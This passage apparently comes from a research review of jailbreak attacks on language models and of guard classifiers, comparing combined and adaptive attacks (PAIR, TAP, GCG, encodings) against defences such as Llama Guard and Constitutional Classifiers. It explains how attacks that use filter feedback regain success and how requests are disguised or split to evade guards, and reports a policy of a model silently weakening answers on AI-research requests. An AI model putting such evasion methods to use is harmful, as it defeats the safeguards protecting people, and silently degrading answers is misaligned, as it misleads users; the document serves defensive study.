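An attacker can also try several attacks in turn. The combined success rate then falls between that of the best single attack and the sum of all the attacks' rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured where real attacks fall in that range.

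Maple and colleagues first tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target model's answers. PAIR comes with three templates that prompt the attacking model to use role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds on 100 HarmBench requests covering seven categories of harm. A classifier then judged the answers. The table gives the success rates after one round and after three.

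| Template | Mistral-7B, one round | Mistral-7B, three rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, one round | Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 53% | 28% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 55% | 31% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 69% | 35% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 88% | 66% | 93% |

The best single template succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral-7B and 75% of requests to Qwen3-0.6B. At least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests to Mistral-7B and 93% of requests to Qwen3-0.6B.

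A developer who tested Mistral-7B with only the best template would find 31 requests that the model seemed to handle safely, but another template succeeded on 19 of them. On Qwen3-0.6B, another template succeeded on 18 of 25 such requests. The developer would also have to pick the best template first, and the average success rate over all nine combinations of template and number of rounds was only 39.7% on Mistral-7B and 51.6% on Qwen3-0.6B.

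Maple and colleagues found the same pattern with bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model an invented code and sends the request in it. They tested 36 versions. On Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81% of requests, and every request succeeded with at least one version. The figures were 52% and 85% for Qwen3-0.6B, and 17% and 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who ran only the best version on Llama-3.1-8B would miss more than half of the requests that succeeded with at least one version.

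The PAIR templates overlapped surprisingly little. If they had succeeded independently of one another on Mistral-7B, the share of requests on which at least one worked after a single round would have been

1 − (1 − 0.19)(1 − 0.17)(1 − 0.24) = 0.489, or 48.9%,

which is almost exactly the 48% observed. After three rounds the prediction is 93.4%, somewhat above the observed 88%.

But part of the gain may come from trying three times rather than from using three different templates. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so repeating the same attack also raises the chance of at least one success. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Vicuna-7B for five answers to each DeepInception prompt instead of one, the success rate rose from 32% to 66%. They also sent requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2-7B. None succeeded on a single try, but when they sent each request 100 times, their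 judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. When they read the answers informally themselves, they put the share at 42%.

Maple and colleagues gave each template one try per request, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to know which requests are unsafe, since a single test misses many of them either way. It matters more for the claim that different methods complement each other. Testing that claim would require comparing one try each of three templates with three tries of the best one.

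All of these were also versions of a single method, and none used an optimised suffix. The PAIR results therefore do not test whether GCG and GPTFuzzer overlap even less than three PAIR templates do, though that is a reasonable guess because the two methods work so differently.

### With a guard in place

Most of this evidence measures success against a target model with no guard, which is a more serious limitation. A combined prompt may produce harmful answers more often but also be easier to detect. In the invented example, adding a template to the suffix doubled the rate of harmful answers from 32% to 64%. That advantage would disappear if a guard let through fewer than half as many combined prompts as suffix-only prompts, assuming that passing the guard doesn't depend on how the target model would respond. An output guard could reduce the advantage further, because a complete harmful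 answer is easier to recognise than a vague one.

Proponents of combining attacks can reply that guards are also trained on particular kinds of attack. A guard trained to catch one kind may miss another, so an attacker with two methods has two chances to get past it.

Guards catch some attacks much more often than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard in front of Vicuna-7B against two attacks designed to account for the guard. One placed combinations of stock sentences around the request, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request. The first succeeded in 3% of 300 attempts and the second in 19%, even though the second tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard classified the stock sentences as a jailbreak but many of the rewritten requests as harmless.

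Using both attacks succeeded in 64 of the 300 cases, hardly more than the 58 for the second attack by itself. The first attack succeeded in only 9, including 3 where the second also succeeded. A developer who had tested only the first would therefore have missed 55 successes. The main benefit of trying both was to avoid relying on the weaker one.

Newer guards may leave attackers little to gain from GCG in particular. In Min and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of GCG from 13.0% to 2.0% and that of jailbreak prompts collected online from 14.3% to 9.6%. It barely affected ActorAttack, which spreads a request over a conversation (16.3% to 16.2%). The guard's protection depended on the method, but an attacker who already had a working readable method would have gained little by also trying GCG suffixes separately.

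It is harder to show that narrow training causes these differences. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts but did substantially worse on three kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. These included requests encoded in Base64 and requests disguised as code, so the guard may simply have failed to decode them.

Young's comparison of public and newly written prompts does not clearly support this case once harmless prompts are excluded. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones. But the public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, which this guard almost always classified correctly, while all but 10 of the 145 new prompts were meant to be blocked. Among prompts that should be blocked, Llama Guard 3 caught 21.8% across the whole test and between 19% and 27% of the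 new ones, so there is no clear drop.

Qwen3Guard's detection rate still drops after the same adjustment. It caught 82.0% of such prompts overall but only 29% to 36% of the new ones. However, the new prompts may just have been harder to judge. One asked what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from trying many attacks against a guard, in tests on models that read images as well as text. The study tested eleven ways of encoding a request against five guards and two target models. With the best single guard in place, the average attack succeeded only 17–20% of the time, but at least one of the eleven succeeded on 66% of requests to one model and 82% to the other. Four of the guards could not read text inside images, so some attacks avoided them altogether. The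 gain over the best single attack would also be smaller than this gain over the average one.

How often combined attacks succeed on commercial systems depends heavily on the defences. The research organisation FAR.AI built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining techniques from a list of 67. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report how many were universal, meaning they worked on at least 75% of requests in one of five areas such as biological weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Some techniques in the random combinations added nothing or lowered the success rate, so the choice of techniques mattered as well as the number.

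Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations as well as individual jailbreaks. None of the 1,500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which they attribute to more than a year of work on layered defences. They left out attacks that search against a live target, including GCG, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

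## The case that combining attacks makes them easier to catch

A jailbreak changes how the target model responds to a request. A guard classifier only labels the request, so text that pushes the target model to comply may not affect the guard in the same way, and may even make the prompt easier to flag. A combined attack adds both a template and a suffix, so by this argument it should be easier to catch than either method alone.

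### Why added text can count as evidence

A simple model of a guard shows how two weak signs can add up to a strong one. Let A be the event that a prompt is an attack, T that it contains a jailbreak-style template and S that it ends in a jumbled suffix. If T and S occur independently of each other, both among attacks and among harmless prompts, then

odds(A | T, S) = odds(A) × [P(T | A) / P(T | not A)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)].

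Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack, that templates like those fuzzing generates are 50 times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts, and that suffixes like those optimisation produces are 100 times as common. A prompt with only the template then has a 4.8% chance of being an attack, one with only the suffix has a 9.1% chance, and one with both has an 83.3% chance. A guard that blocked anything above 50% would miss either method alone but catch the combination.

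The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the guard has learned to treat both features as signs of an attack. Prompt Guard's training is meant to teach it something like this. Llama Guard is trained to detect harmful subject matter, and added text can also distract a guard of that kind, as GCG suffixes did in Schwartz and colleagues' tests. For such a guard, the argument depends on whether the harmful request stays recognisable among the added text.

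Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that a jailbroken model often still recognises a request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) identified two directions in a model's internal activity, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. A detector they built from the harmfulness signal performed as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across different jailbreak methods.

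*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, where the harm and refusal directions diverge in some layers. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harm signal remains. A jailbreak that removed both signals might also hide the request from a guard built on a similar model.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a second copy of the target model, instructed to act as a filter, very effectively blocked some jailbreaks that worked on the target itself. One filter's stated reason was that the prompt invoked a "developer mode", a known jailbreak technique. That may not be what produced the verdict, but it at least points to the text the jailbreak added.

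A template can even make the target model more likely to refuse. When Chu and colleagues sent their questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with no jailbreak, each model answered 39% of them. When they placed the same questions in three popular templates from the internet, the success rate was between 0% and 2%. Meta had probably trained these models to refuse well-known templates, which would make the template a better warning sign than the question inside it.

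### A handwritten template with a searched suffix

LAA, the template-and-suffix attack in Chu and colleagues' tests, is the tested attack most similar to a combination of GPTFuzzer and GCG. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their random search tries changes to the suffix and keeps those that make the target model more likely to begin its response with a chosen token, such as "Sure". The search needs only the model's token probabilities.

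Adding the suffix made the template much more effective against unguarded models. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the template alone succeeded on 70% of requests to Mistral-7B, and the template with the suffix succeeded on all of them. On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked. Adding the suffix raised the success rate to 50%, and refining the search raised it to 100%. These results support the claim that templates and suffixes complement each other, at least in their effect on the target model.

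Later papers often call this attack "Adaptive", which can be misleading here. Andriushchenko and colleagues sometimes adapted the template to the target model, and the search adapts the suffix to the same model, but neither step takes a guard into account.

### Testing the attack against guards

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack and others with a guard checking both the prompt and the answer. They merged five collections of test prompts and removed prompts that were too similar, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

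Xin and colleagues ran nine attacks on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with seven of those attacks and Crescendo, which escalates a request over several turns of conversation. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

They tested six filters. Four are trained classifiers, namely Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and InjecGuard, which detects injected instructions and whose developers tried to reduce false alarms. The fifth, GradSafe, pairs a prompt with a compliant answer such as "Sure" and examines the gradients this produces in a language model, so it can check only prompts. The sixth was o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, which they asked whether the text was harmful.

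The next table gives the results for Mistral-7B with Llama Guard.

| Attack | What it does with the request | Success with no guard | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adds a handwritten template and a searched suffix | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Adds a readable suffix from a trained model | 46% | 93% | 48% | 6% | Not reported |
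| DeepInception | Places it in nested fictional scenes | 52% | 90% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| PAIR | Revises the prompt with a language model | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 2% |
| TAP | Works like PAIR, but explores several versions and drops weak ones | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites it and places it inside another task | 85% | 85% | 87% | 7% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable text around it | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 9% |
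| DrAttack | Splits it into parts | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | Encodes it within a coding task | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% | 1% |

The end-to-end figures come from a separate breakdown in the same paper, and its totals do not always match the other columns. DrAttack's pass rate, for example, is 16% in that breakdown rather than 26%. Xin and colleagues describe the first Llama Guard, built on Llama 2, but link to Llama Guard 3, so it is unclear which version they used.

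The Adaptive attack had the highest success rate without a guard and the lowest with one. AutoDAN was almost as successful against the unguarded model, at 98%, but 13% of its attempts passed both checks and 9% also produced a harmful answer. ReNeLLM had a lower success rate without a guard, 85%, and a pass rate of 7%.

Llama Guard flagged at least 99% of the Adaptive prompts made for each of the other four open models and for GPT-4 Turbo. The reported rate for GPT-4o was 90%, but that figure is doubtful because Llama Guard also reportedly flagged 93% of GPT-4o's answers, even though the attack succeeded on none of the requests. Both figures match those for ReNeLLM, so they may be a copying error.

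Xin and colleagues conclude that filters easily stop attacks that lack what they call semantic stealthiness, because their prompts read as openly malicious. Most of the attacks search only for prompts that make the target model comply and don't penalise those that look suspicious. An attack can therefore have a high success rate against the target model and still be detected often.

Xin and colleagues cite ReNeLLM as an attack that does take account of appearance, and say it holds up longer against some filters. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 34% of ReNeLLM's prompts for Mistral-7B, compared with 49% of AutoDAN's and 100% of the Adaptive attack's. But it also flagged 59% of the answers to those ReNeLLM prompts, so ReNeLLM's overall pass rate was 25%, below AutoDAN's 37%. ReNeLLM also passed less often than AutoDAN with Llama Guard.

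How an attack treats the request seems to affect Llama Guard's detection rate more. The two attacks with the lowest prompt detection rates, CodeChameleon and DrAttack, encode the request or break it up. Llama Guard flagged at least 90% of the prompts from Adaptive, AdvPrompter and DeepInception, which add text around the request. AutoDAN is an exception, since it also works mainly by adding text but was flagged less often. GCG and GPTFuzzer both leave the request readable, so combining them would add more text without hiding the request.

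Disguising the request had a drawback. CodeChameleon got 57% of its prompts past Llama Guard, but it succeeded on only 42% of requests even with no guard, and the output check caught nearly all of those successes, leaving an end-to-end success rate of 1%.

Output checks were especially effective against the Adaptive attack. Llama Guard flagged about 99% of the harmful answers it produced, compared with about 70% for TAP and 73% for DeepInception. A possible reason is that the Adaptive attack's strength against the target model gets it fuller and more direct answers, which are easier to recognise as harmful.

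### What the filters flag when nothing is wrong

These detection rates would mean little if the filters also flagged most harmless prompts, so Xin and colleagues ran each filter on the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts with no jailbreak applied. The table compares the results with detection rates for the Adaptive prompts made for Mistral-7B.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Adaptive prompts flagged |
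|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 75% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so its detection rates in this study don't show how well it detects attacks. This happened even though Xin and colleagues set a strict threshold, flagging a prompt only if its "jailbreak" and "injection" scores totalled at least 0.99.

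This also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Xin and colleagues name Prompt Guard and o3 as the filters that stop even the stealthier methods. Without Prompt Guard, the claim depends mostly on o3, which wrongly flags about one harmless prompt in seven. The paper's average pass rates are also too low because they include Prompt Guard's zeros. Leaving out Prompt Guard raises AutoDAN's average on Mistral-7B from 22% to 27%.

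Llama Guard's results are much more reliable, since it flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts. A chart in the same paper shows 10%, so small differences between filters are weak evidence. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult because they were designed to share topics and alarming words with the harmful ones, so the false positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. Llama Guard was also the fastest filter, at 0.028 seconds per sample, while o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost about one US cent.

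The comparison between plain and Adaptive prompts is the best evidence in the study that added text can make an attack easier to detect. InjecGuard flagged fewer than half of the plain harmful prompts but all of the Adaptive ones. OpenAI's moderation service went from 77% to 100%, and Llama Guard, which had little room to improve, went from 96% to 100%.

But most of the other attacks made Llama Guard less likely to flag a prompt. For example, its detection rate fell from 96% on plain requests to 67% on AutoDAN prompts. GradSafe did worse even on the Adaptive prompts, flagging 75% of those made for Mistral-7B and only 23% of those made for Llama-2-7B. GradSafe relies on how a Llama 2 model reacts to a prompt paired with a compliant answer, so a suffix designed to change how readily a model complies may interfere with the signal GradSafe uses. A guard that only classifies text would not be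 affected in the same way.

These results don't show whether the filters detected the Adaptive attack because of its template, its suffix or the combination. Xin and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, and they did not include GCG or GPTFuzzer. If Llama Guard flags every prompt that contains this template, adding a suffix makes detection neither easier nor harder. It would also help to know how often the filters flag a harmless question with the same template and suffix, because a high rate would show that they were reacting to the added text rather than to the request.

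### Does the result hold in other tests?

Chu and colleagues' tests support part of the argument. In the version of their study with eight target models, they also ran eight defences together, including three versions of Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and a perplexity filter. The average success rate fell from 85% to 0% for LAA, from 55% to 0% for GPTFuzzer and from 57% to 2% for GCG. DrAttack still succeeded 34% of the time, TAP 19% and PAIR 17%.

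Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the handwritten templates that some attacks start from. Prompts built from these templates resemble one another, so a classifier can learn the pattern. They are also long. Prompts from LAA, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN averaged over 300 tokens, compared with about 15 for the plain questions, so the attacker's additions made up about 95% of the text. A combination based on GPTFuzzer would have the same weakness.

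Prompt Guard was one of the most effective defences in this study, and its results here are more credible than those in Xin and colleagues' test because it cannot have been flagging everything. With Prompt Guard as the only defence, TAP still succeeded 59% of the time and DrAttack 55%, only slightly less than with no defence. But Chu and colleagues scored the defences on how many attacks they stopped, so the effect on ordinary users of running all eight together is unknown.

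The results for Llama Guard alone are less favourable to the argument, because they show that a joined template and suffix is not always easy for a guard to recognise. In the earlier comparison, the first two versions let through more than half of the LAA prompts, while version 3 caught 90% of them. If Xin and colleagues used version 3, as their link suggests, the two studies roughly agree. If they used the first version, the gap between 55% and 0% needs another explanation, such as the milder questions in Chu and colleagues' set.

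The perplexity filter caught most GCG prompts but no LAA prompts, which is another reason for caution. In the simple model above, the guard can detect both warning signs in a joined prompt, but in LAA prompts the long readable template probably hid the suffix's.

### When the attack is aimed at the filter

One objection is that almost none of these attacks were designed to evade the filters, which might alone explain their high detection rates. Xin and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this with TAP, using Mistral-7B as the target model and OpenAI's moderation service as the filter.

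The standard version of TAP stopped as soon as an answer received the highest harmfulness score from GPT-4. The modified version stopped only if the answer also passed the moderation filter. The table gives the results.

| Version of TAP | Filter in place | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 97.6% | Not reported |
| Standard | Yes | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Modified to account for the filter | Yes | 88.3% | 3.42 |

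The filter reduced the standard attack's success rate by 69.2 percentage points, but the modified attack regained 59.9 of them, using 68% more iterations on average. Xin and colleagues stress that the filter still made jailbreaking require more resources and that the modified attack never matched the success rate against an unguarded model. Both points are true, but going from about two iterations to between three and four is a small obstacle for an automated program.

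Some of the gain may also have come simply from extra tries. The standard version of TAP stopped once it had jailbroken the target model, even if the filter then blocked the answer. The modified version kept going, so it had more chances to produce an answer that the filter missed. The test does not separate the effect of these extra tries from the effect of changing the prompts in response to the filter.

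An attack that rarely gets past a filter it ignores may succeed more often once it takes the filter into account. One attack and one filter are enough to show this, but not to show how large the change would be for other attacks and filters. OpenAI's moderation service missed 23% of the plain harmful prompts, while Llama Guard missed 4%, so Llama Guard might be harder to get past. The attacks also differ, because TAP can rewrite its whole prompt, while the Adaptive attack keeps a fixed template and searches only for a suffix. If Llama Guard recognises the template, changing the suffix may not help much, but an attack that also varied its template, as GPTFuzzer does, would have more room to adjust. Xin and colleagues did not test such an attack against a filter it had taken into account.

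## The case that adaptation matters more than combination

A third position is that the number of methods in an attack matters less than whether the attacker can find out how the guard responds. An attacker with that feedback will keep changing the prompt until something gets through, and may need only one method. Without it, the attacker may combine a template and a suffix that the guard already recognises, which will work no better than using either alone.

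Feedback can greatly improve an attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker has 100 combinations of techniques, one of which passes the guard 90% of the time while the others never do. Picking one at random gives a 0.9% chance of passing. An attacker who can see which prompts the guard blocks has a 90% chance of finding the combination that works by trying each one once, and can then reuse it on other requests.

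In Xin and colleagues' test, the modified version of TAP received this kind of feedback from a moderation filter and regained most of the success it had lost to the filter. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, reports that an attack designed for a layered pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for conventional attacks.

Published test results are a poor substitute for feedback from the guard itself. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector for prompts that try to override a system's instructions, and found that the best one changed with the test setting. A combination that did well against one guard on one benchmark may therefore do badly against another.

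### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run some of the longest tests of guards against human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards, one for prompts and one for answers, trained on data generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the target model may and may not help with. The model may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

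A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues then translate, paraphrase and rewrite them using known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and add a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms. A combination of known techniques may therefore resemble examples already in these guards' training data.

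The output guard scores an answer while the target model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer partway. For an answer with tokens t₁ … t_T and a label y (1 if the whole answer is harmful, 0 if not), training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_{k=1…T} BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. Summing it over every token trains the guard to predict from an answer's opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues include with weight λ to reduce overfitting.

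Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that worked on all ten. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers were detailed enough to count, then allowed one more try. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

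None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Because a real attacker could use several jailbreaks in turn, Sharma and colleagues also counted everything each participant had found across all their reports. This added little. By the stricter standard of matching an unguarded model's detail, the most successful participant had answers to six questions, compared with five for the best single report.

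The attacks in the best reports mostly worked by rewording the questions to look innocent or by drawing out long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. Established universal jailbreaks were not among the successful attacks. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was far too strict for a real product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version aimed at questions about chemical weapons, which used less compute and had a much lower refusal rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published alongside the paper, reports an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% without the guards and 4.4% with them. The guards increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

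The automated test built its prompts by combining known techniques, some of which were designed to get around classifiers, but it did not revise the prompts in response to what the guards blocked. Human attackers could revise theirs in February 2025, when Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week with eight questions to get through. About 3,700 hours were spent on it by 339 people. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal.

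The methods that worked best included encodings, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. Combination and adaptation are hard to separate here, because participants could use several techniques and see which ones worked. The 4.4% figure isn't directly comparable with the demo result, because it is a share of prompts, while the demo result is a number of people who found a way through all the questions.

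Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack because participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and the guards stayed the same all week. The demo is therefore good evidence of what attackers can do with generous feedback, but even then a universal jailbreak took thousands of hours of collective effort.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

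*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing found in the original design. Some attacks broke a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless to the input guard. Others made the target model disguise its answer, so an output guard that read only the answer could not interpret it. A GCG suffix or a GPTFuzzer template does neither, so combining them would not exploit either weakness.

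These attacks also made the target model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. They warn that the wide gap between the two attacks suggests attackers could find versions that reduce capability less.

Their main fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate guards, so they next put a cheaper classifier in front of it and passed on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the target model's own internal activations, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier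 reads it too, and the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
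| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the separate guards worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation required.

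The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the separate guards, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none, assuming each discovery was independent. The payments and questions also changed between rounds. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the separate guards in their own study refused only 0.073%.

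A footnote in the paper is better evidence that the attacker matters. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme found one for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper does not report how much of the experts' advantage came from feedback and how much from skill, tools or time.

### Defences that expect a different attack

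Attackers don't always need feedback, because an ordinary attack may happen to be one the defence wasn't designed for. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences that operators can add to a model running on their own computers. They used 100 readable jailbreak prompts, none written to beat a particular defence, from more than 40 public sources. For each defence, they identified what it assumes about attacks, predicted what would happen if the assumption were false, and tested the prediction on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

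The table shows the five defences that they tested on single prompts.

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | The attack is in a fragile suffix | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | Deleting a suffix exposes the harmful request | 13.2% |
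| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks some words, has the model fill them in, and repeats this before voting | Filling in the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords several copies and votes | Rewording breaks the attack | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | Attacks are improbable text | 11.5% |

Most of these assumptions hold for GCG, whose jumbled suffix stops working if a few characters change. Deleting the suffix leaves the plain request. A role-play scenario works through its meaning, which survives misspellings and paraphrase. Erase-and-Check had the same average result whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and none of 3,000 records had a perplexity score above the threshold.

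The sixth defence monitors a conversation and adds up signs of harm. Pratap and colleagues implemented it with the rule

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i measures how much more typical turn i is of a harmful conversation than of a harmless one. The monitor stops the conversation when G_i reaches a threshold. This works only if the turns of an attack push the total upwards, and attackers can avoid that by spreading a request over turns that look harmless.

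Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12.1% of those and 15.1% of the rest, so it was slightly less likely to flag a conversation when the attack had worked. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They did not specify how to add up the evidence, so the rule Pratap and colleagues chose for this may explain part of the gap.

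The differences between the single-prompt defences are less informative. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so the averages depend mainly on Phi-4 (24% attack success) and Granite 4.1 (56%). Some of the changes must be noise, such as the rise from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts. SmoothLLM appeared to raise attack success on Phi-4 to 38% (p ≈ 0.03), but the study made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so one or two results like this could easily occur by chance. Self-Denoised Smoothing did seem to help Granite 4.1, where attack success fell to 28% (p < 0.001).

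The audit suggests that adding a GCG suffix to a GPTFuzzer template would gain little against these defences. The defences might disrupt the suffix, but the template would remain, so the combined prompt would probably do about as well as the template alone. However, Pratap and colleagues did not test combined prompts, and none of the six defences was a guard classifier. Llama Guard looks for harmful subject matter, which a readable prompt usually still contains, so it may not fail in the same way.

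### Limiting what attackers can learn

If adaptation matters most, developers can make attacks harder by revealing less about their guards. The studies above don't measure how much each restriction would help, but the drawbacks for honest users are easier to see.

A refusal is most useful to an attacker if it reveals which safeguard blocked the request and why. Developers can hide this by giving the same reply to every blocked request, but honest users then lose the explanation they need to reword a harmless request or report a mistake. That loss matters more when a guard blocks many harmless requests, and Anthropic knowingly accepted a high number of false positives for biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5.

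The delay can be serious. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in in July 2026 when the cloud model it relied on refused to analyse forensic data, which slowed the response. People in that position need to know immediately when a safeguard is blocking them so that they can use another tool.

A developer can also hide the safeguard completely. Fable 5 launched with a policy of limiting its own effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests related to developing frontier language models (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Such a safeguard would be hard for attackers to study, but honest users could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made the safeguard visible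 after strong criticism and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also notifies users when Fable 5's classifiers block a request and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, so honest users still get an answer, but attackers learn that their request was blocked.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. Participants found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final 2026 system. An account limited to 100 queries a day would need over five years to send that many. Skilled attackers would need fewer queries, and they could use more accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some criminals appeared to be using compromised company accounts. A strict limit would also stop honest customers with heavy workloads, including researchers who test safeguards.

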